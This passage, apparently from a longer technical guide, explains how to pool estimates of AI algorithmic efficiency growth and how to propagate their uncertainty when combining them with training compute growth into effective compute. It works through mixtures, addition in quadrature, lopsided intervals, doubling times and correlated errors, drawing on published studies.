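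Random-effects pooling has two weaknesses for efficiency estimates. First, as Deeks and colleagues stress, its confidence interval covers only the centre of the studies' distribution, so with enough studies the interval becomes narrow however much they disagree. Second, the centre is right only if the studies' biases roughly cancel out. Whitfill suspects that differences between developers bias most of the published fits in the same direction. If so, pooling won't correct the bias.

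It also needs more studies than are usually available. Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian-Laird method most suitable for ten or more results. Deeks and colleagues describe an adjustment that allows for the uncertainty in τ, but with only two studies it multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of 1.96. For the two efficiency estimates, this adjustment gives a range from a 45,000-fold yearly loss of efficiency to a 2.5-million-fold gain.

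**A mixture** treats the sources as competing possibilities. The analyst gives each source a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, and then draws a rate from that source's distribution. Repeating this many times builds up the pooled distribution. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, has two parts, which *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) sets out for surveys of economic forecasters:

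variance of the mixture = average variance of the sources + variance of their centres

The second part, the disagreement between the estimates, doesn't shrink as the number of sources grows. With equal weights for the two efficiency estimates, the variance is 0.038 + 0.189 = 0.227, so disagreement accounts for 83% of it.

| Method | Centre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weighting | 7.5× a year | 4.0× to 14× |
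| Random effects | 7.4× a year | 1.0× to 52× |
| Mixture, equal weights | 7.4× a year | 1.3× to 42× |

A mixture is easy to explain and works with only a few sources, but Koepke and colleagues point out that it often gives a much wider range and tends to have several peaks. In this example, the centre of 7.4× falls between the two estimates, where the mixture has very little probability. They also call it "statistical malpractice" to try every method and keep the one that gives the expected answer.

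For efficiency growth, a mixture is usually the safest of the three because there are few estimates, many share data, and some are probably wrong. The mixture's weights are a matter of judgement, but readers can see them.

### Tadepalli's pool of four rates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli pools four efficiency estimates as one input to a model of whether AI research could become self-accelerating. The input should be the growth rate of inference efficiency, the useful work a trained AI system does per unit of compute. However, three of the four sources measure training efficiency, which is the kind used in effective compute.

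| Source | Natural-log rate | Yearly multiple | Log standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running open models | 1.17 | 3.2× | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 0.99 | 2.7× | 0.29 | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent part of training gains | 0.09 | 1.1× | 0.29 (borrowed) | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5× | 0.47 | 1/6 |

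Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the weight because it comes closest to inference efficiency. The estimate gets no more than half because it rests on a small set of open models over a short period, while the training estimates cover about a decade and measure compute directly.

Tadepalli models the growth rate as lognormal, so the standard deviations in the table apply to its logarithm. A log standard deviation of 0.40 means that a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the rate by about 1.5. Each value comes from the source's published interval, except for the scale-independent part. That source gives no interval, so Tadepalli uses the spread from Ho and colleagues' estimate.

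The pooling rule is to average everything with the same weights:

centre = Σwᵢgᵢ = 0.92

log standard deviation = Σwᵢsᵢ = 0.40

The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year.

This averages the sources' spreads but leaves out how far apart their central estimates are. If all four sources had spreads of 0.40, the pooled spread would be 0.40 whether their rates were identical or a hundredfold apart. The rate of 0.09 has a sixth of the weight, yet under the pooled distribution the probability of a rate of 0.09 or lower is less than one in 100 million.

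A true mixture of the same four distributions, with the same weights, has a median of 0.96 and a 95% range of about 0.07 to 2.5, or 1.07× to 12× a year. Its log standard deviation is about 1.0, two and a half times Tadepalli's. Disagreement among the four estimates accounts for roughly 84% of the variance, and most of that comes from the rate of 0.09.

Tadepalli calls the rule a linear pool and prefers it to a log-linear pool, which raises each distribution to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Tadepalli's concern is that a log-linear pool gives more influence to sources with narrow ranges, and the scale-independent estimate has a narrow range only because Tadepalli borrowed one. The concern is justified, since a log-linear pool would raise that estimate's share of the weight from 17% to 27% and lower the centre to about 0.54. But a mixture also keeps the chosen weights fixed,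 so it is not a reason to leave out the disagreement between the estimates.

The name is also confusing, because *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* uses "linear opinion pool" for a mixture, and Koepke and colleagues use "linear pool" the same way. Tadepalli's rule is closer to what *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* calls a Vincent average. That method averages the sources' quantiles, so each end of the pooled range is the weighted average of the sources' corresponding ends. For the four rates, it gives a 95% range of 0.40 to 2.1, almost the same as Tadepalli's.

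Averaging quantiles can be the right choice when each range is already well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside it as often as they should. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* prefers it for this reason, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts from its weather models would make the combined range too wide. The same argument would support Tadepalli's rule if the four efficiency ranges were well calibrated for the same quantity. They can't all be, because the 95% range for the scale-independent rate, with its borrowed spread, is 0.05 to 0.16, and none of the other three ranges goes below 0.37.

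The mixture isn't clearly right either, because the low rate measures only part of the progress that the others measure. It comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 comes from changes that save more compute in larger training runs, and a further factor of 2.6 is the same at every scale. Tadepalli's pool includes only the 2.6×. Using the full gain, which corresponds to a rate of 0.80, would raise the pooled centre from 0.92 to 1.04.

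One argument for using the smaller figure is that Tadepalli's model holds compute fixed, and gains that depend on ever larger training runs might not continue without them. But that would be a reason to adjust the other training estimates too, rather than to average an estimate of one part of progress with estimates of the whole. If an analyst drops the scale-independent estimate and keeps the relative weights of the other three, the mixture's 95% range is about 0.46 to 2.6. The lower end is close to Tadepalli's, but the upper end is still higher, at nearly 14× a year instead of 7.5×.

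### When estimates agree but measure different things

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, that estimates can be misleading even when they agree. He compares three well-known figures. Epoch AI gives a halving time of about eight months; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses 4× a year, which is a halving time of 6 months; and an estimate based on the falling price of running open models gives 3× a year, or 7½ months. Byrnes thinks there are "three totally different stories" behind these figures, even though they look like independent confirmation of one rate.

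On this account, Epoch's figure largely reflects growth in the size of training runs. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. A developer who adopted transformers in 2018 and then only added compute would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic gain, or almost 40% a year.

Byrnes suspects Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But the extra operations already appear in the compute trend, so multiplying the compute and algorithmic trends would count the improvement twice.

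The price-based figure concerns the cost of running models, not training them. Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, in which small, cheap models trained on the largest models' outputs improve as the largest models do.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the correction of its training settings, have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes better data, which he considers important but hard to quantify.

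Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models, and several commenters disagreed with his analysis. One pointed out that Epoch's dataset contains models of many sizes and dates, so the fit should in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale, though noisily. Byrnes had also objected that 4× a year for seven years would be an implausible 16,000-fold gain. Another commenter noted that Amodei was guessing the current rate, and the rate could have been lower in earlier years. The double-counting explanation is also a guess about what Amodei meant. The point about inference is harder to dispute, because the price-based study measures a different quantity by design.

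Tadepalli draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of agreement, saying that the price-based and training measurements agree because their rates are close, and pooling both. Inverse-variance weighting would go further and count the agreement as extra precision. Pooling the 8.4-month estimate with the price-based 3.2× gives 2.9× a year and cuts the standard deviation from 0.140 to 0.114 OOM. Random-effects pooling gives the same answer, because the estimates are so close that τ comes out as zero. No pooling formula can show whether two similar numbers measure the same thing, so the analyst has to check that before pooling them.

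Byrnes's comparison of GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open-source model, shows how much that check can matter. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5× a year, a figure that could be mistaken for an efficiency estimate. Byrnes roughly attributes 6× of the fall to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to using the hardware better, 5× to better learning algorithms and 8× to better data. The two hardware factors mostly let a developer perform more operations for the same money, so they belong with training compute. The algorithm and data factors multiply to 40×, or 1.7× a year.

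## Applying the error-propagation formula

When both growth rates are in OOM a year, the central rate for effective compute is the sum of the two central values. Adding the two standard deviations would overstate the uncertainty, because unrelated errors partly cancel when one estimate is too high and the other too low, and both estimates are rarely far off in the same direction.

### Why errors add in quadrature

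Let e_C be the error in the growth rate of training compute and e_A the error in the growth rate of efficiency, each measured from its average. The error in the total is e_C + e_A, and its square is

(e_C + e_A)² = e_C² + e_A² + 2 e_C e_A

The variance is the average squared error, so averaging both sides gives

Var(g_C + g_A) = Var(g_C) + Var(g_A) + 2 Cov(g_C, g_A)

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product e_C × e_A. The product is positive when both estimates err in the same direction and negative when they err in opposite directions. For uncorrelated errors the positive and negative products balance, so the last term vanishes. Taking the square root leaves addition in quadrature:

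s_E = √(s_C² + s_A²)

The formula has the same form as Pythagoras's theorem. The two standard deviations are the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the combined standard deviation is the long side. If one of the two is much larger than the other, the combined standard deviation is only slightly larger than the larger one.

This derivation does not depend on the shape of the distributions. The analyst assumes a normal distribution only when converting the combined standard deviation into a 90% range. The calculations below assume zero covariance, which needs a separate check.

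### The worked example

The inputs are Epoch AI's growth rate of 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) and the 8.4-month halving time (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) from the first version of the paper by Ho and colleagues. Their standard deviations are 0.0535 and 0.1403 OOM, given to one more digit than before to limit rounding error.

1. Add the centres: 0.699 + 0.430 = 1.129 OOM a year.
2. Square the standard deviations and add them: 0.0029 + 0.0197 = 0.0226.
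3. Take the square root: 0.150 OOM a year.
4. Multiply by 1.645 for a 90% range: 1.129 ± 0.247, or 0.882 to 1.376 OOM a year.
5. Raise ten to the power of each figure to get yearly multiples.

Effective compute therefore grows about 13.5× a year, with a 90% range of 7.6× to 24×. Its doubling time is 3.2 months, with a range of 2.6 to 4.1 months.

The range is symmetrical in logarithms, so each end differs from the centre by a factor of 1.77. In yearly multiples, the upper end is much further from the centre than the lower end, so no single "plus or minus" figure describes both sides.

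### Multiplying the ends of the ranges

A common shortcut is to multiply the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. With the published intervals, this gives 7.2× to 38× a year, but one is a 90% interval and the other a 95% interval. For a fair comparison, both should be 90% ranges based on the standard deviations above. Those ranges are 4.1× to 6.1× for compute growth and 1.6× to 4.6× for efficiency growth, and multiplying their ends gives about 6.5× to 28×.

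In logarithms, the shortcut adds the half-widths directly, which gives 0.088 + 0.231 = 0.319 OOM, compared with 0.247 OOM in quadrature. If the errors are independent, the shortcut's range is 29% too wide. Each rate has a 5% chance of lying above its upper end, so the chance that both do is one in 400. The shortcut's range of 6.5× to 28× would contain the true value with a probability of almost 97%.

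In its international guide to measurement uncertainty, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) shows that standard deviations add directly when every pair of errors has a correlation of +1. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges together, and the high ends together, implicitly assumes this correlation.

The shortcut makes the range only moderately too wide here because one input is much more uncertain than the other. With two equally uncertain inputs, the range would be 41% too wide, and with four it would be twice as wide as it should be. A forecaster could easily have four, since Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to three sources (more chips, longer training runs and better chips), and efficiency would be the fourth.

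Adding the half-widths is reasonable when they are hard limits on a systematic error, meaning a fixed error that affects every measurement. In *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, a US National Bureau of Standards guide for physical scientists, Ku (1966) adds such limits directly because the signs of the errors are usually unknown. Ku notes that some scientists combine them in quadrature instead, assuming that some will cancel, and passes on a colleague's advice to state which method was used. But 4× and 6× are the ends of a 90% confidence interval for compute growth, not hard limits.

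### Which input sets the width

Variances add, so the total variance of 0.0226 can be split between the two inputs. Compute contributes 0.0029, or 13%, and efficiency contributes the other 87%. The standard deviation for compute is 38% of the one for efficiency, but because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the variance for compute is only 15% as large.

Although most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency, training compute accounts for most of the growth, at 0.699 of the 1.129 OOM a year, or 62%. Ho and colleagues found a similar split when they extended their trend over 2014 to 2023. They estimated that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, with slightly under two thirds of that growth coming from physical computing.

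The variance shares indicate where better measurements would help:

| Change to the inputs | Standard deviation, OOM a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 7.6× to 24× |
| No error in compute growth | 0.140 | 7.9× to 23× |
| Half the standard deviation for efficiency | 0.088 | 9.6× to 19× |
| No error in efficiency growth | 0.054 | 11× to 16× |

Perfect knowledge of compute growth would narrow the range by less than 7%. Halving the uncertainty in efficiency would narrow it by 41%.

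These shares depend on the intervals the analyst chooses. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had a wider interval for compute growth in language models, 3.1× to 7.3×. If that is a 90% interval, compute's share of the variance rises to 39% and the combined range becomes 6.8× to 27×.

The wider efficiency interval in the NeurIPS abstract by Ho and colleagues, 2 to 22 months or 1.5× to 64× a year, instead lowers compute's share of the variance. If it is a 95% interval, it implies a standard deviation of 0.416 OOM, and compute's share falls to 1.6%. If it is a 90% interval, as the abstract labels it, the standard deviation is 0.495 OOM and the share is 1.2%. The conclusion is the same whichever label is correct.

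With the 95% reading and that version's combined central estimate of 7.5 months, effective compute grows about 15× a year, with a 90% range of 3.1× to 74×. Removing the error in compute growth would lower the upper end only to 73× and leave the lower end at 3.1×. Using Scher's forecast for MIRI, 20× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, would reduce compute's share to about 0.5%, although that forecast covers only catch-up progress.

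More accurate training compute figures for individual models might still reduce the error in efficiency growth, because researchers calculate efficiency from those figures. The 1.6% covers only the error in the compute trend.

### The general formula

Adding in quadrature is a special case of a formula that works for any smooth calculation. Suppose a result y depends on several inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_N. If the input errors are small, the error in the result is approximately

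e_y ≈ (∂y/∂x₁) e₁ + (∂y/∂x₂) e₂ + … + (∂y/∂x_N) e_N

Each partial derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the result changes when only that input changes. Squaring and averaging as before, with uncorrelated errors, gives

s_y² = Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² sᵢ²

The formula is a first-order approximation because it treats the calculation as a straight line near the central values. For a sum, every derivative equals 1, so the formula reduces to adding the errors in quadrature.

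Analysts can also apply the formula without calculus, using a numerical version described by JCGM. The analyst calculates the result with one input raised by its standard deviation, then again with that input lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two results is that input's contribution to the uncertainty. The analyst repeats this for each input and adds the contributions in quadrature. The method is convenient in a spreadsheet, where the formula linking the inputs to the result may span many cells.

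Applied to a product, the general formula gives a well-known rule. Let m_C and m_A be the yearly multiples for compute and efficiency, with standard deviations u_C and u_A measured in multiples rather than OOM. Their product is m_E = m_C × m_A. Its derivative with respect to m_C is m_A, and its derivative with respect to m_A is m_C, so

u_E² = m_A² u_C² + m_C² u_A²

Dividing by m_E² gives the relative-error rule:

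(u_E ÷ m_E)² = (u_C ÷ m_C)² + (u_A ÷ m_A)²

Relative errors therefore add in quadrature when quantities are multiplied. If one factor is uncertain by 3% and another by 4%, the product is uncertain by 5%. The rule resembles the calculation in OOM because a small change in a quantity's natural logarithm nearly equals the quantity's relative change. For larger changes, the two calculations give different results.

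### When the formula is exact

The first-order formula omits curvature terms, which are zero for a sum. JCGM points out that taking logarithms turns a product into an exactly linear calculation. The standard deviation of 0.150 OOM is therefore exact, given the two input standard deviations and a covariance of zero.

The 90% range also assumes that both errors are normal and independent. Their sum is then normal, so 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Assuming normal errors is equivalent to assuming that both yearly multiples are lognormal. In a supplement to the guide, JCGM (2008) confirms that the formula agrees with a full calculation of the distribution when the model is linear and the inputs are normal. It describes the problems for which the formula is exact as a small but important group.

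Even an exact calculation can give too narrow a range. Ku warned that the computed uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than the actual one, because nobody knows the functional form exactly and the chosen variables rarely include every source of error. Both reasons apply to effective compute, since the product C × A assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, and the interval for efficiency leaves out errors such as the bias from differences between developers.

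### Large errors in yearly multiples

The relative-error rule works well for errors of a few percent. Applied to the yearly multiples in the worked example, it goes badly wrong.

The interval of 4× to 6× gives compute growth a standard deviation of 0.61, or 12% of 5×. Efficiency grows 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, which gives a standard deviation of 1.15, or 43%. Multiplying the two growth rates gives 13.5× a year for effective compute. Adding their percentage errors in quadrature gives 45%, or a standard deviation of 6.0. The 90% range is then 13.5 ± 9.9, or 3.6× to 23×.

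The upper end is close to the correct 24×, but the lower end is less than half the correct 7.6×. This lower end is also below the one for compute growth alone, so even if compute grew at the slowest rate in its interval, AI methods would have to become less efficient every year to reach it. The whole published interval for efficiency shows improvement. A normal distribution with this centre and spread also has a 1.3% probability of producing a negative multiple, and negative multiples are impossible.

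Part of the problem comes from converting the efficiency interval to a single standard deviation. The interval's upper end is 3.7 above the centre and its lower end only 0.9 below, but the standard deviation of 1.16 spreads that width equally over both sides. The straight-line approximation causes the rest. Multiplying the standard deviations in OOM by 2.303 instead gives relative errors of 12% and 32%. The combined range is then 5.8× to 21×, which is better but still too low at both ends.

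One might blame the first-order formula for leaving out part of the variance. For independent variables, the exact variance of a product is

Var(XY) = μ_X² s_Y² + μ_Y² s_X² + s_X² s_Y²

where μ_X and μ_Y are the averages. The first two terms are the first-order formula, and the third is what it omits. Kurdi and Nadarajah (2025), in *Variance of the Product of n Random Variables*, give the general version for any number of independent factors:

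Var(X₁X₂…X_n) = Π(sᵢ² + μᵢ²) − Πμᵢ²

Here Π means multiplying the terms for all the factors together. The formula is convenient when an analyst splits compute into several parts.

The extra term widens the range by less than 1%. If 5× and 2.7× are the averages, the exact relative error is √(0.0148 + 0.1868 + 0.0028), or 45.2% instead of 44.9%. JCGM recommends adding higher-order terms when a calculation is strongly nonlinear, and for a product of normal variables the next set of terms adds up to exactly this extra term. But the main error comes from putting a symmetrical range around a skewed distribution, which a more accurate variance doesn't correct.

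The lopsidedness also makes the average higher than the median. Ku shows that the average of a curved function differs from the function evaluated at the average by roughly half the second derivative times the variance. For 10^g, with g averaging 1.129 and a variance of 0.0226, this difference is about 0.8, so the average growth is 14.3× a year, while the median is 13.5×.

### Lopsided intervals

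Working in logarithms removes the lopsidedness only if the errors are symmetrical in logarithms, which those in the first version's efficiency interval are not.

When limits are not symmetrical about the estimate, JCGM suggests that it may be appropriate to move the estimate to their midpoint. Moving the efficiency estimate from 0.430 to 0.528 OOM raises the combined rate to 17× a year, with a 90% range of 9.5× to 30×. The width in OOM stays the same, but the rate and both ends of the range rise by a quarter. This change has a larger effect than removing all the uncertainty in compute growth would. However, it replaces Ho and colleagues' median with a midpoint, which they did not estimate.

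The problem is much worse with the interval of 1.5× to 64×. A normal distribution with the same width in OOM, centred on the 7.5-month estimate, has a 95% range of 0.46× to 20×. The lower end would mean that efficiency more than halves each year, and the upper end is less than a third of 64×. Centring the distribution on the interval's midpoint in OOM instead raises the combined growth rate from 15× to 49× a year. The formula can still show which input contributes most of the variance, but it can't give reliable ends for the range.

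### Doubling times

Doubling times combine through their reciprocals. Ho and colleagues used this rule to combine gains in the use of parameters with gains in the use of data, and it works equally well for compute and efficiency:

T_E = 1 ÷ (1/T_C + 1/T_A)

With inputs of 5.2 and 8.4 months, T_E is 3.2 months. Adding their standard deviations, 0.41 and 2.5 months, in quadrature without the derivatives would be a serious mistake. It would give a combined standard deviation of 2.5 months and a 90% range of −1.0 to 7.4 months.

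The general formula multiplies each standard deviation by the corresponding derivative of T_E, which is (T_E/T_C)² for compute and (T_E/T_A)² for efficiency. The combined standard deviation is then 0.40 months and the 90% range is 2.5 to 3.9 months, equivalent to 8.7× to 26× a year. This range is close to the result in logarithms and may be slightly better, since the efficiency interval is less lopsided in months than in OOM.

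The agreement disappears when the errors are larger. The table shows the first-order formula's results on three scales, first for the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months and then for the interval of 2 to 22 months, treating both as 95% intervals.

| Scale | Narrower efficiency interval | Wider efficiency interval |
|---|---|---|
| OOM a year | 7.6× to 24× | 3.1× to 74× |
| Yearly multiples | 3.5× to 23× | −116× to 146× |
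| Doubling times | 8.7× to 26× | 6.4× to 158× |

For the wider interval, even the two plausible answers differ by a factor of two at both ends. When changing the scale affects the result this much, the errors are too large for the formula, and simulation is a better choice.

Doubling times have another problem when growth might be close to zero. As growth slows to zero, the doubling time rises to infinity, and if the quantity shrinks, the doubling time becomes negative. Ho and colleagues had this problem when they refitted their equation without transformers, which removed nearly half of the models. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

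Converting the two ends gives growth rates of −0.12 and 0.10 OOM a year. The central estimate converts to 0.41, which lies outside that range. The interval in months passes through zero, which represents infinitely fast progress, and leaves out the very long doubling times that represent almost no progress. A standard deviation calculated from its ends would therefore be meaningless. If such an interval comes from many refits of a model, the analyst should convert the doubling time from each refit to a growth rate, then take the interval from those rates.

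## Checking whether the errors are independent

The range of 7.6× to 24× a year assumes that the errors in the two growth rates are uncorrelated. For past growth, the assumption fails if an analyst who overestimates compute growth also tends to misjudge efficiency growth. Errors in these historical estimates often offset each other, which narrows the range. Future growth rates will probably rise and fall together, since a slowdown in compute might also slow the improvement of algorithms, and this widens the range for a forecast.

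### When compute growth cancels

Some researchers estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting compute growth from a larger total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives one such estimate from the time horizon, a measure of AI agents' abilities developed by the research nonprofit METR. An agent's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

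Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Let g_Y be its growth rate, and let γ be its elasticity to compute, the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

They took g_Y from METR's data and g_C from Epoch AI's estimates of the same models' training compute. For γ, they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. Rearranging gives

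g_A = g_Y ÷ γ − g_C

The result is 1.27 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61, or 3.5× a year (1.9× to 37×).

Suppose compute really grew 4× a year but the analyst believes it grew 5×. The compute rate is then 0.097 OOM too high, and the efficiency rate is too low by the same amount. Adding the two rates gives

g_C + g_A = g_C + (g_Y ÷ γ − g_C) = g_Y ÷ γ

Compute growth has dropped out, along with its error. Only errors in g_Y and γ affect the total.

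Adding in quadrature misses this. Let s_R be the standard deviation of g_Y ÷ γ, and assume its error is unrelated to the error in compute growth. The variance of the efficiency rate is then s_R² + s_C², and its covariance with the compute rate is −s_C². The full formula gives

s_E² = s_C² + (s_R² + s_C²) − 2s_C² = s_R²

Adding the errors in quadrature leaves out the covariance term and gives s_R² + 2s_C², which counts the error in compute growth twice, although that error has no effect on the total.

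Treating the errors as independent is a small mistake here. The standard deviations are 0.054 OOM for compute growth (s_C) and 0.327 OOM for this efficiency estimate (s_R), and adding them in quadrature gives 0.331 OOM instead of 0.322. If s_R were as small as s_C, quadrature would make the range 73% too wide.

Mixing sources can cause a larger error. With the seven-month doubling time and the published elasticity of 0.454, g_Y ÷ γ is 2.62, or about 13.7× a year. Since the efficiency estimate is 3.5×, compute in the sample must have grown about 3.9× a year. An analyst who instead multiplies 3.5× by Epoch AI's separate compute trend of 5× gets 18×, not 13.7×. The cancellation is complete only if the analyst adds back the same compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues subtracted.

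Errors in the elasticity, γ, don't cancel. If γ were a fifth lower, the total would rise from 13.7× to 26× a year. Whitfill and colleagues warn that two model families may not represent AI models in general.

The 2025 efficiency estimate of 6× a year has the same structure, because b is what remains of a capability score after subtracting k × ln(training compute). Ho and colleagues found that scores at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Dividing by their k of 0.168 and exponentiating gives roughly 26× a year for effective compute, without using the compute trend. For estimates like these, calculating the total directly is safer than splitting it into two rates and adding them again.

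### Dividing the credit between time and compute

Regressions that fit performance to compute and release date together have a related problem. Compute has grown steadily over time, so the data often fit several divisions of credit almost equally well. Suppose a capability score rises by 0.30 points a year while compute grows 0.70 OOM a year:

| Points gained per OOM of compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Efficiency growth, OOM a year | Total growth, OOM a year |
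|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Every row matches the overall trend exactly. Only models that used unusually much or little compute for their date can show which row is right. Efficiency growth is the yearly gain from better methods divided by the points gained per OOM of compute, so underestimating the benefit of compute makes the numerator too large and the denominator too small, and both errors inflate the result.

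The algebra in Whitfill's note on selection bias shows when the distortion is worst. In a simplified equation with dataset size as the only resource, the bias in the efficiency rate is

bias = −(g_A + g_D) × c ÷ (v + c)

Here g_D is the growth rate of datasets, c is the covariance between log dataset size and the quality of a developer's methods, and v is the variance in log dataset size that release date doesn't explain. When datasets grow in step with time, v is small, so even weak selection causes a large bias. The bias is proportional to total growth, not just to algorithmic progress. If c is a quarter of v and the two growth rates are equal, the estimated efficiency rate is 40% too low.

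This trade-off mainly makes the efficiency estimate more uncertain. It produces a correlation with compute growth only if the same models determine both rates.

### Shared compute figures

Several studies rely on the same outside estimates of undisclosed training compute. If Epoch AI's figures for the newest closed models are too high, the compute trend will be too steep. The new models will also seem to have needed more compute than they did, so efficiency growth will look too slow. The two errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel.

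The correlation can also be positive. If overestimates of compute grow with a model's size, they stretch the compute scale. In the middle row of the table above, stretching the scale by 10% raises compute growth from 0.70 to 0.77 OOM and lowers the benefit per OOM from 0.25 to 0.227 points. Efficiency growth then rises from 0.50 to 0.55 OOM, so both rates are too high.

Counting one improvement under both headings has the same effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer that buys chips designed for lower-precision arithmetic and adapts its training methods to use them, cutting costs by a factor of 1.3. The developer might record the saving as algorithmic progress while an outside analyst counts it as extra compute.

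In the worked example, the correlation is probably close to zero. The 8.4-month estimate comes from parameter counts and dataset sizes for models from 2012 to 2023, and Ho and colleagues did not subtract Epoch AI's compute trend to get it. The estimate of 5× a year is based only on the leading models since 2020, so the two datasets probably have few models in common. Assuming independence is reasonable for these two historical rates, but less so for estimates that subtract compute growth.

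### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Future growth rates could be linked even if the errors in past estimates are unrelated. One possible link is that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers and older LSTM models on the same web text. The models were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. With ten times as much compute, the gap between the loss and an assumed floor of 1.9 shrank by about 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement that a transformer gets from a tenfold increase, so the transformer's efficiency advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute rises tenfold.

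Most other changes behaved differently. A transformer without four of the main design changes made since 2017 improved with scale almost as quickly as a modern one, so those changes saved a similar proportion of compute at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. In the paper's 2026 revision, they estimate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

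The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about the largest models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude or more. In the paper's own sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction produced total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout.

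Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in 2026. The article uses the paper's first version to estimate how much efficiency would have risen without compute growth. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual compute trend, but it would have risen 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the remaining progress comes from the switch to transformers.

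The true dependence on scale could be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the gain's size, but both found that it increases with compute.

The strength of the link between efficiency and compute also depends on the reference year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but has no annual gain compared with ordinary transformers, because their model assumes that advantage stays at 2×. A forecast that uses 2012 methods as its reference therefore has both faster efficiency growth and a stronger link to compute than one that uses recent methods.

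### Research also needs compute

Better algorithms come partly from experiments, which use compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Researchers may therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

Whitfill and colleagues express this dependence with a standard economic model of research:

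dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and φ describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^φ. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

g_A = (λ ÷ φ) × g_E

If experiments and training runs keep constant shares of total research compute, algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of both effective compute and the time horizon.

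Adding the growth rates as if they were independent gives a much smaller slowdown. In the worked example, halving compute growth from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM a year reduces total growth from 1.13 to 0.78 OOM a year, a fall of 31%.

| Effect of halving compute growth | Total growth, OOM a year | Yearly multiple | Fall in total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth doesn't change | 0.78 | 6.0× | 31% |
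| Only the scale-dependent part slows | 0.64 | 4.4× | 43% |
| Efficiency growth slows, but research staff keeps growing | 0.62 | 4.2× | 45% |
| Efficiency growth halves | 0.56 | 3.7× | 50% |

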